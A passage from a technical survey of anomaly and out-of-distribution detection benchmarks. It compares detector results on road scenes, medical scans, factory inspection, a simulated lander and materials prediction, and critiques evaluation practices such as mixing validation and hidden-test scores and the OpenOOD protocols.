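The ranking changes again under mean $F_1$, the component-level score. On the obstacle track, UEM is second in AP but behind PixOOD and maximized entropy in mean $F_1$. LR is only sixth in AP in the full survey but has the best mean $F_1$, 21 points above RbA's. LR's segments come from SAM, so they tend to cover whole objects, whereas a detector that scores single pixels can rank them almost perfectly and still leave ragged regions and specks. RbA has the highest AP, but somebody who wanted each obstacle outlined once would pick LR, unless the 100% was unacceptable to them.

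PEBAL is a more extreme case. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected hidden-test results from the organisers of Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. All four detectors below trained on sample outliers. RPL adds a trainable module to a frozen network, here with an extra training component called CoroCL. Each cell gives AP and then FPR95, in percent:

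| Detector | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 86.6 / 8.6 | 30.0 / 35.1 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| PEBAL | 92.4 / 1.7 | 44.2 / 6.2 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 / 0.8 | 46.0 / 4.4 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
| RPL with CoroCL | 96.0 / 0.5 | 55.4 / 2.3 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 |

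PEBAL beats maximized entropy on both Fishyscapes sets, but on the obstacle track its AP is 4.98%, against 85.1% for maximized entropy. Training on pasted objects, which Static also uses for testing, can't fully explain PEBAL's uneven results, because the other three detectors also trained on outliers and did well on the obstacle track. When PEBAL detects 95% of obstacle pixels, it flags 13% of the normal ones, fewer than MSP does. Its AP is still low because some normal pixels score higher than the obstacles, and the images contain very few obstacle pixels.

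### Validation scores and hidden-test scores

Many papers also report results on the small public validation sets, which can be misleading. Xia and colleagues report an AP of 96.9% for RPL with CoroCL and 92.8% for Mask2Anomaly on the obstacle track's 30 validation images. The order reverses on the hidden images, where Mask2Anomaly scores 93.3% and RPL 85.9%.

Some comparisons mix hidden-test and validation scores. Mu and colleagues list APs of 70.8% for RbA and 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a gap of 25 points, but the 46.0% is a hidden-test score. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists the same 70.8% for RbA as a validation score and gives Mask2Anomaly a validation score of 69.4%, so the two methods are about level when compared on the same data. Yan and Elger's table also mixes scores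 on Fishyscapes Static, where the figures for Mask2Anomaly match its hidden-test results and the rest of the column contains validation scores.

Yan and Elger's detector uses a trained Mask2Former unchanged. It takes the query that usually segments the road, fills in the outline of its mask, and treats the gaps in the original mask as possible obstacles. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the known categories, so that cars and people don't count as anomalies. This is close to the hole-finding strategy that critics of the obstacle track had warned about.

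Compared with Maskomaly, the detector it extends, the method raises AP on the validation images from 88.5% to 93.2% on the obstacle track and from 17.2% to 67.4% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Adding descriptions such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raises AP on Lost and Found to 75.0%. On the anomaly track, where unknown objects can be anywhere in the picture, AP falls slightly, from 94.1% to 92.8%. Finding holes in the road seems useful for driving, but it does not improve the recognition of unfamiliar things elsewhere. Maskomaly's own results, 94.1% on one validation set and 17.2% on another, are a further reason to be wary of claims based on a single dataset.

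Mu and colleagues suspect a related weakness in training on pasted outliers. The pasted objects come from other photo collections, so a network can learn to flag unfamiliar texture regardless of where an object is, even though a traffic cone is a hazard in the lane but not beside the road. They therefore made 6,000 training images by moving objects that already occur in Cityscapes onto the road. Adding these images raised LARAD's AP on the older Road Anomaly set modestly, from 92.1% to 94.1%, but LARAD still flags distant mountains as anomalies. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, LARAD's AP is 77.8%, well below PixOOD's 93.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the very small obstacles in that set.

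### BRAVO: one index for accuracy and unknown objects

Researchers at the car-parts company Valeo organised the BRAVO challenge in 2024, which drew nearly 100 submissions. It tested whether a segmentation network stays reliable when conditions get worse and whether it detects unknown objects. Entrants could train only on Cityscapes in one track, while the other let them choose from seven road datasets, including scenes from India and computer-rendered streets.

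The test images came in six groups. Two contained real photographs, one from the ACDC dataset, taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and the other from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The other four contained Cityscapes scenes altered with raindrops on the lens, light flares, random backgrounds in place of road and sidewalk, or 26 kinds of unknown objects inserted by an image generator. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes the same six groups.

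Vu and colleagues combined the results into two scores. The semantic score covers accuracy on known categories and how well the network's confidence matches its mistakes. The OOD score combines AUROC, AP and FPR95 for unknown objects. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

| Entry, trained on Cityscapes only | BRAVO index | Semantic | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
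| DINOv2 with a linear decoder (winner) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| PixOOD | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Ensemble | 61.1 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| SegFormer (organisers' baseline) | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| RbA (organisers' baseline) | 37.7 | 27.7 | 59.2 |
| DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder (winners' variant) | 64.5 | 49.7 | 92.1 |

The winning entry had a simple design, with a single linear layer on top of DINOv2 as its decoder, and used no outliers. It scored anomalies by low softmax confidence, a method that had performed very poorly on Fishyscapes in 2019. The winners' variant with a Mask2Former decoder found unknown objects better and classified more known pixels correctly, but it lost on the index because its confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. Among the baselines, RbA showed the same pattern, with the highest OOD score and the lowest semantic score. Across all submissions, the two scores were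 uncorrelated (−0.05).

Allowing more training data didn't help. The best entry in the track with seven datasets had an index of 62.6, and PixOOD scored about the same in both tracks (61.2 and 60.8). Vu and colleagues found this the most surprising result. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the winner of the Cityscapes-only track used DINOv2 and the best entry in the other track used a different pretrained model.

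BRAVO's OOD score uses only the SegmentMeIfYouCan images and the painted-in objects. Fog, night, rain and flares count only towards the semantic score, so an entry could do very well on the index and still miss every unexpected object in fog.

### ComsAmy: unknown objects in bad weather

Xia and colleagues built ComsAmy to fill that gap. It has 468 images from the internet with 48 kinds of anomaly, in places ranging from highways to deserts and polar regions. Of these images, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, fog, frost, blizzards, sandstorms or night. An object counts as an anomaly if it fits none of the Cityscapes categories, is on the drivable area or could move there, and is big or heavy enough to matter in a collision. Roadside billboards and small twigs are therefore labelled void.

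About 13% of the pixels are anomalous, nearly the same share as on the anomaly track, so AP values on the two are roughly comparable. Mask2Anomaly drops from 88.7% on the anomaly track to 60.7% on ComsAmy, and its FPR95 climbs from 14.6% to 60.2%. The split by weather looks like this, in percent:

| Detector | Clear: AP | Clear: FPR95 | Adverse: AP | Adverse: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.9 | 68.3 | 19.3 | 83.1 |
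| PEBAL | 40.4 | 55.4 | 21.3 | 84.2 |
| RPL | 65.4 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 61.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9 | 31.5 | 52.3 | 54.1 |

Every detector in the table loses 14 to 21 points of AP in bad weather. Xia and colleagues averaged the scores of RPL and Mask2Anomaly under each single condition, and found that sandstorms, blizzards and rain lowered them more than night, frost and fog did.

The clear-weather results are almost as worrying. RPL flags 44% of the normal pixels when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Weather therefore can't account for the whole drop from the older benchmarks, and unfamiliar landscapes or new kinds of object must cause part of it. The two weather groups also contain different photographs with different objects, and a moose in a blizzard might have been hard to detect on a sunny day too. A fair estimate of the blizzard's effect would need the same scene in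 both conditions.

Xia and colleagues propose a remedy called DiffEEL, which generates training outliers with a text-to-image model, adjusts their size, position and lighting to suit the street scene, and changes the training objective and the anomaly score. On all of ComsAmy, it raised RPL's AP from 59.4% to 66.1%. The generated outliers alone, with the number of objects held constant, raised it to 63.9%, so more varied and realistic samples seem to help. On the hidden obstacle track, however, RPL with DiffEEL scored 84.5%, slightly below RPL with CoroCL.

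### Other roads and other cameras

ComsAmy and the obstacle track change the scenery, camera and objects all at once. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a benchmark that aims to separate the effects of these changes. ISSU has its own training images, so the same method can be trained on either ISSU or Cityscapes and tested on the same scenes. Any difference in the results must then come from the training data. The labels cover both the 19 known categories and anomalies, so one dataset can measure performance on both. Separate tests cover a change of sensor and video, and the still-image test set has 848 daytime and 132 low-light images.

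They conclude that current methods most need to improve at handling new environments and at segmenting very small and very large objects. Changing the environment hurt performance less when the test was restricted to obstacles on the road. That fits the pattern on the older benchmarks, where a detector can rely on the contrast between an object and the surrounding asphalt.

Road detectors can perform poorly on images from a different kind of lens. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, tested them on 360-degree street images, which distort shapes and contain much more background. RbA and Mask2Anomaly raised many false alarms in distorted or cluttered areas. On their DenseOoS dataset, RbA reached an AP of about 51%, while their own method, which uses CLIP and is designed for panoramas, reached 85.6%.

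The most direct test on roads outside Europe is in Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*. They adapted three existing datasets to video, two from Germany and one from India, and retrained or adapted detectors to run on them. The Indian dataset, LidarSOD, has 2,421 frames. They also proposed CC-SAM2, a detector built on SAM 2, the version of SAM that handles video. Each cell gives AP and then FPR95, in percent:

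| Detector | SOS (Germany) | Lost and Found (Germany) | LidarSOD (India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.9 / 95.0 | 0.7 / 95.0 | 0.4 / 95.0 |
| MSP | 72.2 / 20.1 | 7.3 / 56.1 | 1.8 / 27.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 64.8 / 25.1 | 15.0 / 22.8 | 2.6 / 46.4 |
| EAM | 71.8 / 64.4 | 7.3 / 93.3 | 5.1 / 30.9 |
| RbA | 86.2 / 7.7 | 43.0 / 94.4 | 2.1 / 86.4 |
| CC-SAM2 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 57.8 / 6.2 | 14.0 / 25.6 |

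RbA, the detector that scored 95% on the obstacle track, has an AP of 2.1% on Indian roads. Obstacles are rarer there, but that explains only a little of the low score, since guessing would score 0.4% on Indian roads and 0.9% on SOS. Rai and colleagues found many false alarms in every method's output, and even more at night. They attributed these to differences in traffic and street layout between India and the German cities in the training data.

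Their table supports this only in part. RbA's FPR95 is even higher on the German Lost and Found frames (94.4%) than in India, and MSP and EAM also have a much higher FPR95 on Lost and Found. The Indian images also have a lower resolution and show different objects, so the country is one of several things that changed. The Lost and Found results are also far from those in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, where RbA had an AP of 79.3% and an FPR95 of 22.6% on images from the same recordings. Retraining and a different choice of frames apparently caused this drop in performance, so it is risky to draw conclusions from any single row.

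A fourth dataset, from China, has 12,480 frames with cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins on the road. Obstacles fill so little of the picture that random guessing gives an AP of 0.02%. CC-SAM2 reaches an AP of 2.1% and an FPR95 of 3.9%, while Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 0.4% and an FPR95 of 64.6%.

Rai and colleagues argue that detectors should use several frames at once, because an obstacle in one frame is likely to be in the next. To measure consistency over time, they take the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip and compute the share that the detector marks in every frame. They do the same for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two shares, so that a detector can't score well by flagging everything. On the Chinese videos, CC-SAM2 scores 8.3% on this measure and the next-best method scores 1.9%. On Lost and Found, CC-SAM2 scores 54.2%, only two points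 above the largest logit (52.1%), which uses one frame at a time.

It is unclear whether motion explains CC-SAM2's better results. Two other video methods had an AP of about 1% on the Indian roads, no better than the single-frame detectors. Giving CC-SAM2 more frames lowered its AP on SOS from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suggest that the frames, at about three per second, were too far apart to be useful, and that faster video would help. Most of the benefit may instead come from SAM 2's pretraining, much as DINOv2 helped in BRAVO. CC-SAM2's object scores in India were also weaker, with a component-level $F_1$ of 3.3% compared with 14.0% for plain MSP.

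## 2020 to 2026: medical scans, factory inspection and control agents

Hospital scanners and factory cameras work under much more controlled conditions than a camera on a moving car, with the patient or product in roughly the same position and against the same background every time. Detectors in both fields usually learn from normal images alone, which is anomaly detection in the narrower sense. Finding anomalies in these images should be easier than finding lost cargo on an unfamiliar road, and it was easier on the first factory benchmark.

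### The medical challenge

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) began in 2020 at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. It covers both detection and localisation (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022, *MOOD 2020*). Entrants receive two training sets: 800 brain MRI scans, each 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along every side, and 550 abdominal CT scans, each 512 voxels along every side. They must give an anomaly score to each scan in the detection task and to each voxel in the localisation task.

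*Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation* (2020) gives average precision (AP) as the challenge's original metric. AP is a severe test when each voxel is scored separately. A cube-shaped anomaly ten voxels wide fills about one part in 134,000 of an abdominal scan, so random guessing would give an AP very close to zero.

Entrants to the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge submit code, and the organisers run it on hidden data, as with Fishyscapes. The test set mixes normal scans, scans with natural anomalies and scans with artificial ones, according to *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023).

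Entrants therefore had no abnormal scans to learn from, and the successful ones made their own. Foreign patch interpolation takes the same box-shaped region from two training scans, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends them:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,x_j$$

The network takes the first scan, with the blended box in it, as input and learns to predict $\alpha$ at every voxel. The target is zero outside the box. Both scans are healthy, but a piece of one person's bowel doesn't fit into another person's abdomen, so the network has to learn what belongs where. On a new scan, the predicted $\alpha$ is the anomaly score. The method resembles outlier exposure, except that it makes its outliers from normal data.

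For testing, the 2020 paper set aside 30% of the challenge's scans and added five types of artificial outlier to them. The 2023 paper, on an entry to the 2022 challenge, also used artificial anomalies for both training and validation, with new types added for validation. Critics objected to pasted objects in driving images because a detector may only learn to notice the editing, and the same objection could be made here.

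### A runner-up without a neural network

The scan-level results of 2022 give some support to this worry. The second-place method, from *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), uses no neural network. It counts how many voxels have each level of brightness and compares this histogram with those of the training scans. The histogram doesn't record where the voxels are, so randomly shuffling the voxels of a brain scan would not change its score. The method's ranking suggests that a detector could flag many of the hidden scans without any knowledge of anatomy, much as Tack and colleagues' smoothness score could pick out badly resized photographs.

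The same paper reproduced the only entry that had beaten its own method and tested it on a separate benchmark of CT and MRI scans with a wider range of shifts. On CT the entry's AUROC was 56%, barely above chance. The paper attributes this to MOOD consisting mainly of artificial anomalies made with known types of transformation. The result needs some caution because the team was comparing a rival with its own method on its own benchmark, but the drop from first place to near chance is large.

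*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* tested detection methods on scans distorted at five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to heavy. The top MOOD method detected noise and elastic deformation almost perfectly at every level, but it failed at every level on simulated patient movement and errors in the scanner's raw data, so its performance depended more on the type of anomaly than on its severity. Entropy, one of the confidence scores that researchers carried over from classifiers, worked only from the third level upwards, while the brightness histogram detected even the mildest distortions.

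Artificial anomalies are not always easier to detect than natural ones, since a small object in a variable background is hard to find either way. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes a detector that redraws each scan as a healthy one and looks for differences. It did well on three sets of brain lesions, including large ones with little contrast. Its hardest test was a small synthetic organ inserted into abdominal scans from MOOD. This comparison changes the body part as well as the type of anomaly, and the paper notes that scores on MOOD's abdominal task have always been lower than those on the brain task because abdomens vary much more.

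Heidelberg University's summary of the 2020 round reports that algorithms' results closely followed how difficult the anomalies seemed to people. Each algorithm's performance also varied widely between anomalies, which made it hard to recommend any of them for clinical use. The summary suggests using a simple toy test set as a stand-in during development, since scores on it correlated strongly with the final ranking. But the toy set available in 2022, which had six abnormal scans, was too simple to help the team choose between versions of the histogram method, all of which scored 100% on it.

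### How MVTec AD filled up

From 2019, factory inspection had a standard dataset, MVTec AD, made by the machine-vision company MVTec. It has over 5,000 images in fifteen categories of objects and textures. For each category, a detector trains on defect-free images and must then find and outline the defects in a test set whose labels are public.

Papers often report AU-PRO, the area under a curve traced by varying the detector's threshold. The curve plots the share of each connected defect's pixels that the detector flags, averaged over defects, against the share of normal pixels it flags, up to a limit such as 30%. A thin scratch counts as much as a large stain, as in the component-level scores for roads, but AU-PRO doesn't require a single threshold.

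By 2025 the leading methods often differed by less than one point of AU-PRO on MVTec AD. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that such gaps are too small to rank the methods meaningfully, especially since results also vary by chance between training runs of the same method.

Detectors that scored well on MVTec AD could still perform poorly in a factory. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the dataset's backgrounds with random textures and kept the same objects, defects and labels. Popular methods lost between 1.7 and 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed. Since the defects were unchanged, the original scores had depended partly on the tidy backgrounds. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows two recent detectors, GLASS and SimpleNet, marking defects very accurately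 on MVTec AD but missing them on two datasets from real production. These examples were chosen to illustrate failure, but the paper also describes a wide gap between benchmark and factory performance.

### MVTec AD 2

The successor dataset has eight new scenarios and more than 8,000 images. It includes glass vials, fruit jelly, piles of rice and walnuts, and sheet metal. These add transparent surfaces, reflections, overlapping objects and very small defects. At its release, no method that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

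The detector INP-Former extracts typical normal patterns from an image, rebuilds the image from them, and marks whatever it can't rebuild as a defect. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) measured an AUROC of 99.7% for telling defective from good images on MVTec AD, but only 62% to 66% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, depending on how many patterns the model could use. The model was retrained on the new products, so the drop reflects a harder task rather than a failure to transfer from the old products.

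The same experiment shows that the choice of metric still matters when scores are not near the maximum. With one pattern instead of six, the model had a better AU-PRO, at a 5% limit on false alarms, in seven of the eight scenarios. By image AUROC, each version did better in four.

MVTec AD 2 also has two private test sets. Anyone can download the images, but MVTec keeps the labels and scores predictions on its server. The first set has the same lighting as the training images. The second shows the same scenes, with the lighting for each drawn at random from four to six conditions, some of which the detector has never seen. This is close to a controlled comparison, which ComsAmy's road images could not offer for weather. Because some images in the second set still have the usual lighting, the drop in scores between the two sets probably understates the effect of unfamiliar lighting.

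### The VAND challenges of 2025 and 2026

VAND, a workshop on visual anomaly detection at the computer-vision conference CVPR, has run a contest every year since 2023. In 2024 it tested robustness by digitally distorting MVTec AD images, and in 2025 it switched to MVTec AD 2 and real changes in lighting. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, says that entrants could train only on normal images, could submit predictions up to twice a week, and had to publish their code so that reviewers could reproduce the result. The final leaderboard had 136 entries, but only ten teams supplied a report and code.

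The ranking used pixel-level $F_1$, and entrants had to choose their own thresholds, which SegmentMeIfYouCan had left optional.

The table gives mean $F_1$ over the eight scenarios, in percent. The last column is the relative drop in $F_1$ from usual to mixed lighting. The 2026 row comes from a later entrant's paper, and the other rows come from the organisers.

| Detector | Usual lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
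|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48.1 |
| RD (baseline) | 18.1 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8 | 9.0 | 58.7 |
| SuperAD (fourth, 2025) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 9.5 |
| RoBiS (second, 2025) | 51.0 | 46.5 | 8.8 |
| ISVL (winner, 2025) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4.4 |
| SuperADD (entrant, 2026) | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5.3 |

MSFlow was the best baseline under the usual lighting but lost more than half its score when the lighting changed. Relative loss alone is a poor measure of robustness, because PatchCore lost only 8% of its score but had scored close to zero under the usual lighting.

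Four of the five valid entries in 2025 built on INP-Former. ISVL cut the large images into tiles and cleaned up the resulting outlines with classical image processing. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) involved no training. It stores features of normal images from DINOv2, the pretrained vision model that also did well on roads, and scores each part of a new image by its distance to the nearest stored features. PatchCore uses the same principle, but its score was thirteen times lower. Better features and larger images probably explain much of the gap. Thresholds may explain some of it, because a badly placed threshold can greatly lower $F_1$ even when the detector ranks the pixels well.

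The organisers were pleased with the scores but less pleased that some teams used a different network design for each product. No team reported running time or memory use, although all the entries worked on large images and the strongest relied on heavy pretrained networks. The organisers also thought that most teams had combined existing methods because six weeks was too short to develop new ideas.

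The 2026 contest changed the incentives by requiring entrants to the industrial track to use the same design and settings for all eight products. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) also lists a prize of about $6,000 for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance, twice the prize for the best performance.

Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, entered that track with a revised SuperAD. They replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3, examined images in overlapping tiles, and randomly brightened or darkened the training images to imitate changes in lighting. Under stricter rules, they scored about three points higher than the 2025 winner. They compare their scores only with earlier entries, so the paper doesn't show who did best in 2026. Their network has about 840 million parameters, four times as many as the networks that Shoeb and colleagues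 thought too large for real-time use in a car.

SuperADD also sets its threshold more honestly than SuperAD, which chose one for each product from labelled test images. SuperADD sets aside an eighth of the normal training images, scores them, takes the 95th percentile of their pixel scores, and multiplies it by a constant. A factory could do this before seeing any defects. The constant still has to be chosen, and Roming and colleagues settled on a range of 1.3 to 1.5 because it worked well in their experiments.

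SuperADD's $F_1$ averages 57% but varies widely between products. It is 88.5% for fabric, 26.4% for wall plugs and 11.6% for cans, and it falls to 0.4% for cans under mixed lighting. Roming and colleagues say that some defects in the public images of cans are barely visible to the human eye. The detector also tends to miss defects where something is absent, such as an empty vial, presumably because the rest of the image looks normal.

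### Wrong labels and damaged parcels

A second track in 2025 covered logical anomalies, in which every part looks normal but the combination is wrong. The organisers' example is a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. Detectors learned from one to eight normal images and were scored by image-level $F_1$ at the best possible threshold.

The winner, FastLogSAD, scored 93.6%. WinCLIP, an earlier detector that compares images with text prompts, scored 78.0%, only 0.7 percentage points above the organisers' figure for a random model, 77.3%. A detector can score about 77% on this measure by flagging every image if about 63% of the test images are anomalous.

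FastLogSAD scored 92.9% when given one normal image as an example and 94.6% when given eight. Heckler-Kram and colleagues question such results because the test images are public and nobody can check whether the large pretrained models behind the winning entries were trained on them. They recommend judging these detectors on a company's own unpublished images.

The retail track of 2026 moved from factories to warehouses, where items arrive in any position. Its dataset extends the Kaputt dataset, on which *Kaputt* (2025) reports no AUROC above 57%, either for anomaly detectors of the kind that excel on MVTec AD or for leading vision-language models. The detectors struggled with the variety of items and poses, and with having few images of each item undamaged. Much of the success on MVTec AD evidently depended on the product always looking the same.

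### Faults during a flight

When an agent controls a machine, the detector receives a stream of inputs that depend partly on the agent's own actions, whereas a photograph or scan is a single input and the detector's result has no effect on the next one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) presents a benchmark for this setting and demonstrates it on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which an agent has learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft with three engines.

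Each flight lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166. Of the nine kinds of fault, five affect only the recorded sensor readings, for example by adding noise or delaying them, so Mittag and colleagues could apply them to finished recordings. The other four, such as an engine command that sticks, change the craft's path and the decisions the agent then faces, so the team had to introduce them while the simulation was running. They fitted eight detectors on 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights per fault.

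A landing craft behaves differently late in a flight even when nothing is wrong, so comparing a detector's output before and after step 166 can overstate how well it detects faults. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues ran a null baseline on fault-free flights, labelling everything from step 166 onwards as anomalous and computing AUROC. The result should have been 50%, but it was 81% for one detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths drift apart.

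They therefore compared each step of a faulty flight with the same step of a normal flight that had started identically. The drift detector's average AUROC was 90% under the naive comparison but 54% under the matched one, because nearly all of its apparent skill came from telling later steps from earlier ones. This error can't arise in benchmarks made of separate photographs, which have no time order.

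The best detector by matched AUROC was PEDM, which learns to predict the craft's next state $s_{t+1}$ from its current state and action. Several networks each draw several predictions $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$, and the score is the error of the closest one:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

If even the best of many guesses is far off, something about the machine has probably changed. These are the averages over the nine faults. FPR95 treats faults as the positive class, and the delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, with 334 recorded if no alarm comes:

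| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 87.4 | 37.8 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 83.9 | 38.4 | 49 |
| Density of states | 73.0 | 60.9 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0 | 64.2 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 70.5 | 66.8 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9 | 74.3 | 109 |
| Drift of flight paths | 53.9 | 74.2 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 49.5 | 80.6 | 146 |

PEDM has the highest AUROC but is the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold is the highest score it gave to any held-out normal data, so a fault can raise its scores well above their usual level without triggering an alarm. The time-series detector, which summarises the last stretch of flight with statistics such as averages and trends, has an AUROC almost as high and reacts more than five times sooner. It is clearly the better choice for a falling spacecraft, but selecting by AUROC alone would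 favour PEDM. A lower threshold would make PEDM react sooner but cause more false alarms.

A short delay can also mislead, because a detector that constantly sounded the alarm would have a delay of zero. The hardest fault altered the craft's motion only when the main engine fired. PEDM had an AUROC of 64% on this fault and raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. The fastest detector, the cumulative sum, took 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 47%, so its alarms had little to do with the fault.

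Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration on one simulation with one trained agent, and the ranking may well differ elsewhere. The results also do not show whether detectors for image classifiers work on control agents. The Mahalanobis detector here uses the familiar formula, but it measures distances between spacecraft states rather than between features inside a classifier. It was excellent when the readings suddenly jumped to a new range (98%) but weak on subtler faults.

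### Predicting the properties of materials

Materials science is a more direct test of whether post-hoc detectors work in other fields. Chemists use graph neural networks, which represent a material as atoms joined by links, to predict properties that would be slow to measure. These networks can be badly wrong about compounds unlike those they were trained on.

All 15 post-hoc detectors did about as well as chance, with an AUROC of around 50% across four network designs, five prediction tasks and 15 kinds of shift in composition or structure.

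The detectors can fail for two reasons, and a supervised probe can tell which one applies. A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to separate ID from OOD materials, using only the frozen network's features. It can't serve as a detector because its training requires labelled OOD examples. But if a probe succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain the necessary information and the detectors aren't extracting it. In other cases the probes failed too. The network had apparently discarded whatever made the unfamiliar materials different, so a better scoring rule for the same features is unlikely to recover it.

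Some of the failures may also matter less than an AUROC of 50% implies. Where the network predicted OOD materials less accurately than ID ones, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the larger the gap was. A chemist mostly needs a warning when the prediction is wrong, and AUROC does not measure whether an unfamiliar material caused an error.

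## 2022 to 2024: OpenOOD puts forty methods through one protocol

The post-hoc detectors that failed on materials come from image classification, where researchers had published dozens of methods by 2022. But each paper still chose its own test datasets. That year *OpenOOD*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, introduced a code library that runs 35 methods on the same data with the same networks.

Version 1 had nine benchmarks: the factory dataset MVTec AD, four open-set tests that each split a single dataset, and four OOD tests. The ID datasets for the OOD tests were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training photographs. Each OOD test had a near-OOD group of test sets, which were hard to tell from the training categories, and an easier far-OOD group. If a method needed tuning, Yang and colleagues tried only five common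 values per setting and kept the one that did best on validation data.

OpenOOD used common code to compare methods from fields that had rarely been compared. OpenMax, a detector from open-set recognition, averaged an AUROC of 80.6% on the open-set tests, below plain MSP at 83.9%. Methods that did well on the open-set tests usually did well on near-OOD images too, so researchers in open-set recognition and OOD detection had been working on much the same problem.

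Yang and colleagues ran every method in the benchmark only once because they lacked computing power, and they acknowledged this as a weakness. For the same reason, they left methods that change training out of the ImageNet tests, so most of the comparison used small images.

The training outliers were a worse problem. Methods that train on outliers received the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, and the near-OOD group included Tiny ImageNet's test images. Zhang and colleagues, who built the next version, point out that such an overlap turns OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification. Even with this overlap, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of only 76.4% on CIFAR-10, ten points below MSP. Tiny ImageNet also contains dogs and cats, so the training probably made the network less confident about categories it was supposed to recognise. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure cut classification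 accuracy from 77% to 51%. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data "seems not necessary", but with cleaner outliers in version 1.5, outlier exposure scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

### The protocol of version 1.5

Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in June 2023 and published the full paper in 2024. It has four standard benchmarks:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Outliers for training | Outliers for validation |
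|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet categories | 20 Tiny ImageNet categories |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet categories | 20 Tiny ImageNet categories |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet categories | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
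| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-category subset of ImageNet that takes less compute to train on. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection. NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Two other benchmarks add images of known categories under covariate shift.

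Zhang and colleagues require that outliers for training, validation and testing share no categories. They also hold out 1,000 ID images for validation on each CIFAR benchmark and 5,000 on ImageNet-1K. They tune any adjustable detector settings on the validation images alone, whereas several earlier papers had used the test images.

Some test images come from the same datasets as the validation outliers, which weakens the separation between the two. On ImageNet, for example, a detector is tuned on images from OpenImage-O and then tested on other OpenImage-O images in the far-OOD group. It could learn to recognize that dataset rather than unfamiliar images in general. Lee and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dataset identity, not novelty* and found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate the scores on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Their result does not rule out inflated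 scores for detectors that fit more than one number.

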